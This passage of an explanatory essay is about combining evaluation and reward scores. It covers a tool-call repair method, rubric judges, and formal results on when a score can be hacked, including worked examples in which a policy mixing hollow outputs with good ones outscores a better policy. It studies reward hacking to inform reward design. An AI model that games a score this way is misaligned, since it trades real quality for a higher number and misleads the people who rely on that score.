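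*ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows what separate results can reveal. The paper describes a model trained to repair faulty tool calls, the JSON requests with which an AI system operates other software. It reports how often the repaired call fits the schema, how often it achieves the intended result, and how many unrelated fields the repair changes, along with retries and running costs. The last column below is a plain mean of the first two measures, added here and not used in the paper.

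| Method | Fits the schema | Achieves the result | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractRL, small checked corrections | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.954 |
| Constrained decoding of the whole call | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.928 |
| Free rewriting of the whole call | 0.939 | 0.903 | 0.921 |
| Supervised training on small corrections | 0.945 | 0.892 | 0.918 |

Constrained decoding ranks second on the mean although its calls work least often, just as the less accurate model had the higher mean in the Structured Output Benchmark. The methods compared here received different information about each error, but in a second test with equal information, constrained decoding again had the lowest success rate, 0.888, while the others ranged from 0.908 to 0.936.

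Hu and colleagues also use a held-out answer but do not hide the rule. The system receives the schema and the error message, and the program records every step before comparing the result with the correct call. Training still needs one number, so their reward is 1 for success minus weighted penalties for side effects, retries, forbidden actions and length. Fixed checks prevent invalid calls from reaching the tool.

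Publishing the components also lets readers apply their own weights. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a judge's verdicts on each criterion can be used to calculate which of two answers scores higher, but knowing only which answer is preferred isn't enough to work out which criteria it met.

The published score and the training reward can also differ. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps human-chosen weights for evaluation but focuses training on the criteria the model can currently learn from. Readers then get a stable score even if the reward changes from step to step.

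### What no formula can guarantee

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a designer can be certain that raising a score never lowers true quality. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Two reward functions are hackable if one policy has a higher average reward than another under the first function but a lower average reward under the second.

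In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot follows fixed plans, because a plan with a higher score never cleans fewer rooms. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

Once all random policies are allowed, this kind of safety disappears. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if one of them is constant, apart from the case where both rank all policies identically. The running example shows why. Suppose the true values of A, D and the hollow file are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The score, at 0.801, 0.57 and 0.30, puts the three files in the right order. It can still put two programs in the wrong order:

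| Program | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes files like D | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Writes files like A 60 per cent of the time and hollow files otherwise | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The score overrates hollow files, so a random mix of hollow files and high-scoring good files can outscore files with a higher true value. A useful score can rule out every such reversal only if it is a rescaled copy of the true value. This theorem also applies to scores with vetoes, saturation and caps, because they still assign a number to every output.

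The theorem does not imply that training will find a reversal or that the loss will be large. A reversal that loses only a thousandth of a point makes a pair hackable, just as a collapse does. Hackable scores can also differ in risk, since one formula may allow only small, hard-to-reach reversals and another may reward an empty file. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open when a hackable score is safe enough under limited optimisation.

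Whether a reward can be hacked also depends on the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set has some nontrivial unhackable pair of rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set of two, a trained policy and a reference policy, and proves under its assumptions that the repaired reward and the true one are not hackable on that set. Similarly, a benchmark can rank 21 fixed models correctly, but adding another may make the ranking wrong. Training searches a far larger set, and restricting that set to policies with nearly the best score does not restore the guarantee.
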